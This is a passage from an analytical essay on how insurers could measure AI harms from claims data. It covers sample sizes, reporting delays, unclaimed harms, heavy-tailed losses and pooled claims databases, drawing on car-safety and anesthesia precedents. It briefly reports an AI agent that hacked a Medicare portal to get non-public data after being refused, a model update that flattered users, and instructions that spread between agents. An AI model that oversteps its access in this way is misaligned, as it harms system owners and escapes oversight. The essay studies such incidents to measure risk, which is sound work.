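If the insurer wants to study a single model version that lasts six months, each deployment contributes only half a year of data, so it would need about 700,000 deployments in each group to detect a 20% reduction. An insurer that covers 5,000 deployments at a time would need 140 years to collect the data for both groups. A safeguard that halved claims would be much easier to study, and so would a kind of AI that produced one claim per 100 deployment years instead of one per 1,000.

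Even these numbers hold only if claims are independent. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could cause hundreds of claims in a week. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that when a single failure can affect every customer, adding customers doesn't remove the uncertainty. If 200 of the 350 claims came from one faulty update, the insurer would have closer to 151 independent events. More customers would mean more claims from the next faulty update, but wouldn't show how often faulty updates happen.

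### Claims that arrive after the model has gone

Some claims will arrive only after the developer has replaced the model. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents involving automated vehicles took an average of 170 days to enter the AI Incident Database. Insurance claims may take more or less time to arrive, but if a model version is replaced after six months, 170 days is nearly the whole time it is in use.

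Suppose claims take 170 days on average to arrive, with exponentially distributed delays, and businesses use one version of an AI system at a constant rate for six months. When they stop using it, the insurer will have received 39% of the claims that version will eventually cause. A year later, the insurer will have received about 93%. If the insurer compared the version on its last day of use with an older one whose claims had all arrived, the newer version would appear 61% safer even if the two were equally risky.

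The insurer can avoid this by counting, for both versions, only events at least 90 days old and only claims that arrived within 90 days of the event. This leaves fewer claims to compare, and the comparison will still be wrong if customers have started to report losses faster. Claims take longer to settle than to report, so the insurer will have a reliable estimate of claim frequency before it has one of claim severity.

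Harm can also occur long after the use that caused it. Bouska describes a closed manufacturer that has no sales but whose products are still injuring people. Similarly, an AI agent might write faulty software in 2026 that fails in 2028. The analyst should count any resulting claim against the version that wrote the code, because counting it against 2028 usage would attribute the error to a newer version.

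Trout and colleagues think AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past losses alone. They estimate that developing an agent, deploying it and learning from the results takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. By the time an insurer has a good estimate of the losses from one version, few customers may still be using that version.

### Getting more from the data

Analysts can pool claims from related versions to get more data. If four successive versions each had 90,000 deployment years, together they would have 360,000. But the traditional theory assumes that the average claim rate is stable. The pooled rate would be too high for the newest version if each version were safer than the last, and it could be too low if customers gave the newer versions more dangerous work. Pooling is more useful for finding out whether one type of deployment, such as agents that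 can send money, produces more claims than another.

A better option is to study safeguards that outlast individual models, such as spending limits, isolated backups and human approval. The insurer can compare deployments with and without a safeguard within each model version, then combine the results, much as HLDI compares cars of the same model and year. Differences between versions then wouldn't bias the comparison. Six versions, each with about 60 claims without the safeguard and 48 with it, would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in claim frequency. Each version would need about 60,000 deployment years in each group.

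This approach has two weaknesses. Businesses that adopt safeguards may be more careful in other ways, like the car buyers who choose safety features. A safeguard's effect can also change as models change. Human approval might prevent many losses when agents make obvious mistakes, but far fewer once the mistakes are subtle and people are used to clicking "approve". The analyst should check whether the effect shrinks from one model version to the next before relying on the average.

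Insurers could gather data much faster from near misses, which are events that would have caused a loss if a person or a backup hadn't prevented it. If an agent had one near miss per 20 deployment years, an insurer could collect 350 of them in 7,000 deployment years instead of 350,000. Agents' logs can also help. Xu and colleagues applied their method to records of 1,000 real coding tasks and estimated that reviewing or blocking the riskiest actions would cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, though they again used their own rules to assign the losses.

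Near misses are useful only if they rise and fall with claims, but a good safeguard can increase near misses while reducing claims. If a new approval step stops 30 harmful deletions, the insurer may see 30 more near misses and fewer claims. Differences in monitoring also distort near-miss counts, as they do claim counts. Before relying on near misses, an insurer should check that, among many customers with similar safeguards and monitoring, those with more near misses later make more claims. This check also requires claims data, but the insurer can combine claims from every model version it has covered.

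## Checking for harms that produce no claim

Claims data omit near misses, and also the real losses from AI systems of the many people who never claim. The number who do claim can change for reasons unrelated to safety, so an analyst who uses claims to measure harm needs some idea of what happens between a loss and a claim.

### From harm to claim

Suppose AI systems at a group of businesses harm 10,000 members of the public in a year. The table uses invented pass rates to show how many of those cases would reach the insurers.

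| Filter | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 60% | 6,000 |
| They link it to the AI system | 50% | 3,000 |
| They have a legal right to compensation | 40% | 1,200 |
| They find it worth pursuing | 25% | 300 |
| The business has insurance that covers the harm | 80% | 240 |
| The loss exceeds the business's deductible | 50% | 120 |

The insurers pay 120 claims, or 1.2% of the harms. Some people might sue without realizing that AI was involved, but an analyst would struggle to identify their claims. Small losses can be missing from the claims data under policies with a self-insured retention, which resembles a deductible except that the business usually handles the small claims itself.

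The next table changes the pass rates.

| Change | Harms | Paid claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 120 |
| A new law makes businesses disclose their use of AI, so 75% of people link the harm to it | 10,000 | 180 |
| Insurers add AI exclusions, so only 40% of cases have cover | 10,000 | 60 |
| Harm doubles while insurers add the same exclusions | 20,000 | 120 |

In the last row, AI has become twice as harmful and the number of claims hasn't changed.

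Multiplying pass rates like this works only if each rate is measured among the cases that passed the earlier filters. Suppose a quarter of victims sue and half of losses exceed the deductible. If everyone who sues has a loss above the deductible, 25% of cases pass both filters, not the 12.5% that multiplying the two rates gives. Because larger losses are more likely to pass the filters, the average claim is usually larger than the average harm.

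A comparison between two groups is easier than an estimate of total harm:

ratio of claims = ratio of harms × ratio of overall pass rates

If the pass rate, the share of harms that become claims, is the same in both groups, it cancels out of the comparison and the analyst doesn't need to know it. If it differs, a fall in one filter from 50% to 40% is enough to cut claims by 20% with no change in harm. Estimating total harm requires the pass rate itself. If the analyst knew only that it was between 0.5% and 3%, 120 claims could represent anything from 4,000 to 24,000 harms.

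### Five harms compared

The table gives rough judgements of how five very different harms would fare.

| Filter | Wrong answer that costs $60 | Discrimination in hiring | Psychological harm from a chatbot | Medicare data breach | Worse public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed? | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | After 12 weeks | Rarely |
| Linked to AI? | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, because OpenAI reported it | Rarely |
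| Legal right? | Often | Yes, with proof | Unsettled | Unclear | Almost never |
| Worth pursuing? | Rarely | Mostly as a group | For deaths and serious injuries | Doubtful | No |
| Covered? | Often | Often | Doubtful | Unknown | No claim to cover |
| Above the deductible? | No | If many people sue together | Usually, for a death | Unknown | No claim to cover |

If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can return a pair of shoes, she may lose $60. She is unlikely to sue, and if the shop compensated her, it would pay such a small sum itself rather than claim on its insurance. If the same thing happened to 50,000 customers, they would lose $3 million in total, possibly without a single insurance claim. Wrong answers can also go unnoticed. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents often seem to be working normally while producing plausible but incorrect results.

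**Discrimination in hiring.** Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. Out of 1,000 women, it rejects 760, including 60 who would have passed at the men's rate. None of the 760 can tell from her own rejection whether she is one of the 60. Someone has to compare the results of many applicants, and then one lawsuit can cover everyone affected. In January 2026, for example, plaintiffs filed a class action for employment discrimination against Eightfold AI, which makes recruitment software. Claims for this kind of harm may therefore stay at zero for years and then jump, even if the software hasn't changed.

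**Psychological harm.** A person who becomes more deluded while talking to a chatbot is unlikely to notice it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models more flattering, then withdrew it a week later after users complained about behavior such as reinforcing delusions. Even if relatives find the conversations, they may not be able to show that the person would have been well without the chatbot.

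Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots handled 4 million conversations about self-harm badly in 2025. Trout and colleagues counted 173 generative AI lawsuits for 2023–25. Even if all of those lawsuits had been about self-harm, there would be only one for every 23,000 of the conversations. This suggests that lawsuits would reveal little of the problem, although the ratio isn't the share of injuries that lead to a lawsuit, since most of the conversations presumably didn't lead to an injury. Trout and colleagues think that the wrongful death cases that do go ahead could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

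On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct the events that followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed the public tips inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, 12 weeks after the breach.

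Without OpenAI's email, the agency might never have noticed the intrusion, or might have blamed a human hacker. It is also hard to say what the agency could claim for. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information is now public anyway, and that it isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The main loss may have been the time officials spent investigating. An insurer could reasonably record the breach as a small loss, but the Australian government considered it serious enough to plan a new regulator.

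If AI-generated text makes the public slightly worse informed, nobody in particular has lost a definite sum. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the similar example of newsrooms closing partly because of online advertising and social media algorithms. It's unclear whom anyone could sue or for what, and many of those affected barely know they have lost anything. Practically none of these harms become claims, so no adjustment to the claims data can account for them.

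A false statement is more likely to lead to a lawsuit when it has an identifiable victim. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over its AI search feature, alleging that invented statements about the company had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If the same feature misinformed a million people about a medicine, there might be no lawsuit.

### Claims without proven harm

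Claims can also overstate harm. A customer might edit a screenshot so that a chatbot seems to promise a refund, or exaggerate what a real mistake cost. A steady number of false claims makes improvements look smaller than they are. If insurers receive 120 genuine claims and 20 false ones, and a safeguard halves the genuine ones, the total falls from 140 to 80, a drop of 43% rather than 50%. Good logs help because the business can check what the chatbot wrote.

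Legal costs are a bigger problem for severity, because liability insurance typically pays for the policyholder's defence as well as any damages. Suppose 100 people sue, each case costs $50,000 to defend, and 30 of them receive $200,000 each. The insurers pay $11 million, but only $6 million of that is compensation. Even compensation doesn't always prove harm, because a business may settle a weak case for $20,000 to avoid spending $50,000 on lawyers. An analyst should therefore record defence costs separately and note whether each case ended in a judgment, a settlement or no payment.

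New legal theories can raise the number of claims while the technology stays the same. The Florida lawsuits over website chatbots, for example, depended on applying a 1969 law to chat software. A single appeal ruling can also raise claims against thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues report that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. The law can also reduce claims without reducing harm, for instance by giving immunity to companies that meet a certain standard.

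Analysts can partly separate legal change from technical change by comparing states. Suppose a court in one state expands liability for chatbots, and claims there rise from 40 to 88 per 100,000 deployment years. In other states, where businesses use the same models, they rise from 40 to 44. Claims grew by a factor of 2.2 in the first state and 1.1 elsewhere, so the ruling seems to have doubled them. Analysts can also check the dates of the incidents, because if people start claiming for events that happened before the ruling, a change in the technology can't be the reason.

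### Why ordinary claims reveal little about catastrophes

Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses make up much of the total cost. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m ÷ x)ᵃ. Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower value of a means a heavier tail.

Suppose m is $10,000 and a is 1.2. The median loss is then about $18,000, but the average is $60,000, and about one loss in 250 exceeds $1 million. If losses had the same average but followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, only about one in 17 million would exceed $1 million.

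The largest 1% of losses in this example account for 46% of the total cost. An insurer with 50 claims would have a 61% chance of having seen none of these losses, and would probably greatly underestimate the cost of the risk. The estimate improves only slowly as the insurer collects more claims. When a is 2 or less, the variance of losses is infinite, so the formula given earlier for the number of claims needed to estimate overall loss has no finite answer.

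Policy limits also keep the full size of the largest losses out of claims data. Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently manage the risk of AI catastrophes through exclusions and limits in the tens of millions of dollars. In the example, only one loss in 4,000 would exceed a $10 million limit, but with that limit the insurer's records would leave out 21% of the total cost.

Nobody knows whether AI losses follow a distribution like this. Trout and colleagues argue that they could become heavy-tailed, because the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive. If they do, routine losses might reveal little about the worst ones, as in nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) predicted that nuclear incidents costing at least $20 million would occur about once a year, but that the wait for another accident on the scale of Chernobyl would likely be decades, so someone who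 studied five ordinary years of incidents would have learned very little about Chernobyl.

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. It would be a problem even if every AI loss were small. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses and expects an average of 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will nearly always receive between 70 and 130.

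Now suppose that 8,100 of the businesses depend on three model providers, with 2,700 customers each. Each provider has a 1% chance each year of releasing a faulty update that causes a claim from every customer. Those updates produce an average of 81 claims a year (3 × 0.01 × 2,700), and unrelated failures produce another 19. The average is still 100, but the insurer will receive about 19 claims in 97% of years and more than 2,700 in the other 3%. There is a 74% chance that ten years will pass without a faulty update. In that case, an estimate based on the insurer's claims record would be about a fifth of the true risk.

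Real failures would rarely affect every customer. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses. But businesses also share cloud services and agent platforms. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services behind AI agents, and researchers found one flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. None of these weaknesses has yet caused a catastrophic loss, but that is only mildly reassuring, since the insurer in the example would probably have gone ten years without one too.

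### What nuclear insurers used instead

Nuclear insurers had to set prices with very few accidents to learn from. In 1981 Chernick, Fairley and colleagues analysed their premiums in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. According to Trout, the premiums implied that insurers expected one serious accident, meaning damage to the reactor core, per 400 years of reactor operation. The Rasmussen Report, which the US government had commissioned, estimated one per 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 study of actual accidents that found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

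The insurers' estimate looks less accurate against the longer record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor years. That is one event per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor years, so the insurers' estimate was 5 to 12 times too high and the government's was 4 to 10 times too low.

Both results could be right. Operators improved their safety practices after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so one in 400 may have been closer to the truth for the reactors insurers were pricing at the time. Insurers also have a reason to charge for more risk than they expect when they are unsure. They seem to have avoided the government's more dangerous mistake, but they did not necessarily measure the risk precisely.

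The insurers relied on engineers instead of claims. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers US reactors, inspects each site and gives it an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index from the industry's own inspection body. This suggests the inspectors were measuring something real, although all three groups could have missed the same danger. The pool also limits how much it will pay, so its success is better evidence of how often accidents happen than of what the worst one would cost.

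Inspection works only for dangers that insurers think to look for. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had modelled pandemics for years, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing risks they know about, even with little data, and bad at pricing risks they haven't considered. His employer sells AI underwriting, and the point about unconsidered risks doesn't help its business.

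Insurers could test AI agents and their safeguards much as engineers inspect nuclear reactors, but the results would go out of date much faster. Trout and colleagues estimate an eight-month development cycle for AI agents, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants.

### Records that fill the gaps

Other records can capture harms that never become claims, because they depend on fewer of the filters.

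| Record | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Serious incidents, whether or not anyone can sue | The company must notice the incident and judge that the rule applies |
| Developers' disclosures | Harms that victims never noticed | The count depends on how hard the developer looks |
| Complaints | Losses too small to pursue in court | People must still notice the harm and know whom to blame |
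| Surveys of users | Harms that people reported to nobody | Rare harms need enormous samples |

Mandatory reports are the most useful of these for serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires them for some AI systems, but Trout and colleagues say only regulators will have access to much of the data. Australia plans to require AI companies to report incidents to the government quickly, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says there will be "significant penalties".

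In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A duty to report quickly would have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, regulators would also have to require companies to search their logs.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing information, and insurers may not push them to. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes tried to protect policyholders from lawsuits by helping them hide damaging findings. Anonymous reporting systems can help, such as the one NASA runs for aviation. Trout and colleagues would like a US government body to set up a similar one for AI.

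Surveys are the best way to measure the filters, as the household survey described earlier did for car crashes. Researchers could ask chatbot users whether they had lost money because of a wrong answer in the past year and, if so, whether they had complained or claimed. If 3% of 10,000 users had lost money, the 95% confidence interval would be 2.7% to 3.3%. But if a harm affected only one user in 100,000, a survey of this size would probably find nobody who had experienced it.

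Two incomplete records can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose 200 incidents appear in complaints, 300 appear in mandatory reports, and 30 appear in both. The complaints include 10% of the incidents in the mandatory reports (30 ÷ 300). If they include the same share of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000, of which 1,530 appear in neither record. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

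The method assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. This assumption is doubtful for AI incidents, because serious ones are more likely to lead to both a complaint and a report. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too low. Estimating serious and minor incidents separately would reduce this error. Discrimination that no applicant can detect would still be missed, and measuring it requires a different method, such as sending an employer matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

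## Pooling claims from competing insurers

One insurer usually has too few claims to tell whether a safeguard works. The *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* from The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, covers 12 years and includes only 955 claims against anesthesiologists, or about 80 a year, excluding claims for damaged teeth. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 630 claims across the two groups, which this insurer would need nearly eight years to collect.

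Suppose ten insurers each have 35 claims from customers without a safeguard and 28 from customers with it, a tenth of the claims they need. A typical insurer's 95% confidence interval would run from a 51% reduction in claims to a 32% increase, and each insurer would have about a 14% chance of a statistically significant result. If they pooled their claims, the chance would be 80%.

Insurers hesitate to pool claims data because the data help them compete. An insurer that discovers which customers are riskier can charge them more, or let competitors without that information insure them. Trout and colleagues say that in new kinds of insurance, an insurer typically gains an advantage if it can price a risk that nobody else can. They expect this advantage to be brief for AI because the data go out of date within months. Pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, but a pool would reach a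 useful size sooner. A specialist newcomer such as Trout's employer would probably gain more from sharing than an insurer that already has a large record of claims.

### How HLDI does it

US car insurers have pooled claims through the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) since 1972. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the two institutes have more than 100 member insurers, which write 94% of US private car liability premiums. A smaller group of members, with about 85% of premiums, supplies the data. Members share the budget in proportion to their car liability premiums. New members pay 20% of their full share in the first year and 100% by the fifth, and each addition lowers what the others pay.

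Members get the raw loss data, software for decoding vehicle identification numbers and the full archive of HLDI's research. The public gets some of the studies, along with annual results by make and model. An outsider can look up how a car compares with the average but can't rerun HLDI's regressions. Rare models may not appear. HLDI's *By Make and Model* (1996) lists 222 vehicles and omits those with too few sales to give reliable results. A similar table for AI would probably omit most small developers.

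Car insurers may give up little by sharing claims data, because a car model's collision record has only a small effect on most premiums. An AI insurer's knowledge of which systems fail could be a much larger part of its advantage over competitors. HLDI also couldn't simply add AI to its existing work. Its database covers vehicles insured for personal use, as Huang explains, so it wouldn't normally include even a robotaxi fleet. But HLDI's approach has spread to other countries, and IIHS lists similar associations in Canada, Australia and South Korea.

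### The anesthesia Closed Claims Project

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums were rising sharply. In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) started the Closed Claims Project to find out how the injuries happened. Cheney, the project's director, describes it in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (1999).

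A closed claim is one the insurer has finished dealing with. Practising anesthesiologists volunteered to visit insurers, read the closed files and fill in a standard form for each. A typical file held the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the cost of any settlement or award. An investigator then checked the anesthesiologist's judgement of what had caused the injury and whether the care was appropriate. If the investigator doubted it, a colleague also reviewed the claim, and three investigators discussed any remaining disagreement. The database contained no names of patients, doctors, hospitals or insurers, and nobody could match an entry to its original file.

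By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers, which covered about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists practising in the United States. Trout and colleagues describe it as a joint effort by insurers and the ASA, but the ASA paid for all of it. Competition may also have been less of an obstacle than usual, because some of the insurers were owned by doctors, who have an obvious interest in learning how to avoid injuries. The early files came from these insurers and from one commercial company, St. Paul, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's article *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986).

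In 14 of the first 900 claims, a healthy young patient's heart had suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. Six of the patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, even though staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time. A single hospital would probably not have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. The investigators suspected that chest compressions delivered too little blood to the brain while the anesthetic was blocking the nerves that help maintain blood pressure. They recommended giving epinephrine early, and later reports from other doctors supported prompt treatment with drugs.

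Breathing problems were far more common. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, found them in 522 of 1,541 claims, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. In 196 cases the patient had not exchanged enough air, for reasons the reviewers couldn't identify. In 94, staff had put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, and in 87 they had struggled to insert it. Listening to the chest often failed to reveal a misplaced tube, since staff wrongly concluded that the tube was in the right place in 48% of the esophageal cases where they recorded listening.

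The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, seemed likely to catch such problems sooner. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989), reviewers judged that extra monitors could have prevented the injury in 31.5% of the 1,097 claims with enough information, and that the two devices together could have prevented 93% of those injuries. The injuries they considered preventable cost 11 times as much as the others. If that refers to the average payment, they accounted for about 83% of the total paid.

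These percentages may be too high, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* (Caplan, 1992) reports preliminary research in which knowing the outcome strongly biased doctors' judgements of other doctors' care. People reviewing AI incidents are likely to have the same bias. One remedy is to withhold the outcome from some reviewers and see whether their judgements differ.

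The ASA used the project's findings on breathing when it wrote standards requiring pulse oximetry during surgery and in the recovery unit, and carbon dioxide measurement to confirm the tube's position. Cheney says that closed claims were the only substantial national evidence at the time, but doesn't claim that the ASA would have done nothing without the project. A California insurer began writing the ASA's monitoring standards into its policies, according to APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*. Trout and colleagues report that premiums fell by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices.

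### Did anesthesia become safer?

Claims for death and brain damage fell from 56% of the total in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. Cheney points out that this could mean fewer severe injuries or more claims for minor ones. For example, if 56 of 100 claims were for severe injuries and that number stayed the same, a rise in minor claims from 44 to about 125 would lower the severe share to 31%.

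Insurers' figures suggest a real improvement. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, reports that a Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. The earlier rate would have produced 18 claims in a year, so chance can't explain the drop. Harvard's insurer cut anesthesiologists' premiums by 33% in 1989. At St. Paul, anesthesia accounted for 3.5% of malpractice claims and 3.6% of their cost. In a national study from the 1970s, it accounted for about the same share of claims but 11% of the cost. This implies that the average anesthesia claim went from three times as expensive as other claims to about the same.

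The Closed Claims Project can't explain much of these early gains, because it published its main findings on breathing and monitoring in 1989 and 1990. The monitors themselves might explain more. Pierce, who had launched the project as the ASA's president, gave them and the new standards much of the credit, but he also listed better training and better-organized departments, and admitted that people hotly disputed the causes. Some of the improvement came before pulse oximetry and capnometry entered clinical use in the mid-1980s. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (Wood, 1986) reports that St. Paul's claim frequency for all doctors rose by 76.3% between 1979 and 1985, but that anesthesiologists' claims rose more slowly.

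The types of injury are better evidence that monitoring helped. Severe injuries from poor ventilation fell as a share of claims, and those from misplaced tubes fell by less. Severe injuries from difficult intubation, which monitors do much less to prevent, stayed about level. HLDI used the same kind of check when it compared headlight claims by night and by day. Cheney still warns that a retrospective study of claims can suggest a cause but can't establish one.

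Researchers also disagree about how much the death rate fell. Trout and colleagues report that it fell from one death per 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one per 100,000 in the 1990s. But Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed published death rates from 1966 to 2000, added recent data from two university practices, and concluded that the evidence did not support the reported decline. Definitions of an anesthesia death varied a lot between studies. The closed files can't resolve this disagreement because the project had no count of the operations that ended without a claim.

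The project's claim files often didn't show why a child's heart had stopped, so in 1994 its investigators and a group of pediatric specialists set up a registry. The 63 institutions that joined reported nearly 300 cardiac arrests in more than a million anesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000. AI researchers could likewise look for patterns in pooled claims, then ask a smaller group of businesses to report every incident of that kind, along with the number of tasks their agents carried out.

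### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers kept their incident data to themselves for much longer. The market took roughly 20 years to mature, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Major insurers did not form CyberAcuView until 2021. It combines its members' data and gives them the analysis.

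Trout and colleagues think cyber insurance stayed small and unstable partly because insurers didn't share data, used inconsistent policy wording and failed to agree on minimum security requirements. They report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach, and that insurers pass half of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers. These figures don't show how much the lack of sharing mattered, because insurers also have good reason to limit cover and buy reinsurance when one attack can hit thousands of customers. Pooling claims wouldn't remove that risk.

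Pooling also can't recover information that nobody wrote down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe how lawyers limit written forensic reports after data breaches. A report that explains exactly what a company did wrong could help the people suing it, so the company's lawyers may prefer a short report or a spoken briefing. The insurer's file may then record how much the breach cost but not what caused it.

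Malpractice files contained much more detail, partly because lawsuits had already produced expert reviews and sworn testimony. Because the cases were closed, the project's reviewers were also unlikely to affect them. But a claim took about five years from the injury to reach the database. With a similar delay, a claim involving an AI model could arrive long after the model was retired.

Even complete reports on breaches wouldn't be enough to estimate the effect of a security control such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. If 80% of breached companies had it, that would suggest it helps if 95% of all insured companies had it, but not if only 60% did. A pool therefore also has to record whether customers who never claimed had the control.

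### Proposals for AI

Trout and colleagues recommend all four arrangements below. CSIS also proposes a government incident database, which it considers the cheapest of its recommendations.

| Proposal | Best use | Would it include exposure? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database shared by insurers | Comparing claim rates with and without a safeguard | Yes, if insurers include policies without claims | Insurers with the most data have the least to gain |
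| Research body like IIHS | Testing safeguards and studying failures that spread between companies | Only with access to insurers' data | Insurers that don't pay still benefit |
| Voluntary, anonymous government database | Finding unfamiliar kinds of failure | No | The number of reports depends on people's willingness |
| Mandatory reports of severe incidents | Checking which serious cases the insurers missed | Only if the rule also requires figures on use | Companies must notice the incident and admit that it was severe |

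The shared database is the most useful for estimating the effect of a safeguard. Insurers would need to agree on how to record AI's role in a claim and give each incident the same number across insurers, since one faulty update could lead to claims at several of them. They should also start collecting exposure data immediately, because it may be impossible to reconstruct how many tasks a customer's agents performed three years ago.

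A research body would need reliable funding. IIHS can afford expensive crash tests because nearly the whole market contributes. If only specialist AI insurers paid, the budget would be small and general insurers would benefit without contributing. Contributions based on premiums for cyber and liability policies would be fairer, because those policies contain most of the silent AI coverage.

CSIS would model its database on NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System and expects it to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how much they cost. That seems too optimistic, because a voluntary database, like the AI Incident Database, can't measure how often losses occur. It could still be worth building, since the 14 spinal anesthesia cases were valuable without a count of operations.

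Trout and colleagues would model mandatory reporting on US securities regulators' rules for cyber incidents. They argue that voluntary schemes won't persuade developers to reveal near misses that could damage their reputations. But a rule limited to severe incidents would leave out most near misses too. Their reviewers warn that AI is used in so many industries that detailed reports could become a burden, particularly for businesses that don't develop it themselves. A short form with general categories of failure would be easier to enforce, though less useful for setting premiums.

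### Antitrust, confidentiality and settlements

US antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling data on past claims. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. HLDI, for example, holds a Missouri licence as an "advisory organization", according to the Missouri Department of Insurance's *Highway Loss Data Institute*. Trout and colleagues conclude that competition is the main barrier to sharing claims data.

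Antitrust risk is greater if insurers agree on policy wording or on the safeguards they will all demand. Trout and colleagues would leave such coordination to reinsurers, industry associations and regulators. A data body would face less antitrust risk if it published its estimates and let each insurer decide what to do with them. It should take legal advice before admitting AI developers, because an exemption for the business of insurance may not protect them.

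To protect confidentiality, a pool has to choose whose names to remove. HLDI names the car but not its owner, while PARTS, the carmakers' partnership, doesn't publish results for individual manufacturers. The Closed Claims Project removed every name, which suited a study of how injuries happen but made it impossible to compare hospitals. An AI pool should follow HLDI by naming the model and version but not the business that used it. It might also have to withhold results based on only a few claims, because a single large loss could identify the business.

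Trout and colleagues argue that AI data should be easier to share than cyber data, since figures such as how often a model invents facts neither help attackers nor reveal personal information. They are right about error rates, but a log that contains customers' messages could reveal personal information, and a description of a working attack on an agent could help attackers. The pool could share attack details with the developer immediately and with everyone else after a fix.

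Companies often settle lawsuits on condition that the terms stay confidential. The insurer still knows what it paid, and the Closed Claims Project could collect settlement costs because its records were anonymous. Future AI settlements could expressly allow the insurer to report the amount and cause to a pool. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A business facing other lawsuits over the same failure may resist producing one, for the reasons Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe.

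Lawmakers could solve this by barring such reports from court, but that might deprive injured people of evidence. A narrower rule would protect only the copy in the pool and leave the original logs available to courts. Businesses would then have less to fear from contributing, and victims could still obtain any evidence they could have obtained before.

### When to call a pool independent

Neither HLDI nor the Closed Claims Project is independent in the sense of having no interested funder. The table compares them on four conditions.

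| Condition | HLDI | Closed Claims Project |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Insurers pay for everything | The anesthesiologists' own society paid for everything |
| Access to raw data | Members only | Investigators could see the coded claims but not trace them to the original files |
| Unwelcome findings | Found that bans on texting and handheld phones did not reduce crashes | Judged care substandard in 90% of the poor-ventilation claims |
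| Outside replication | NHTSA and PARTS reached similar results on some features from police records | Other doctors confirmed some patterns, but Lagasse disputed the decline in deaths |

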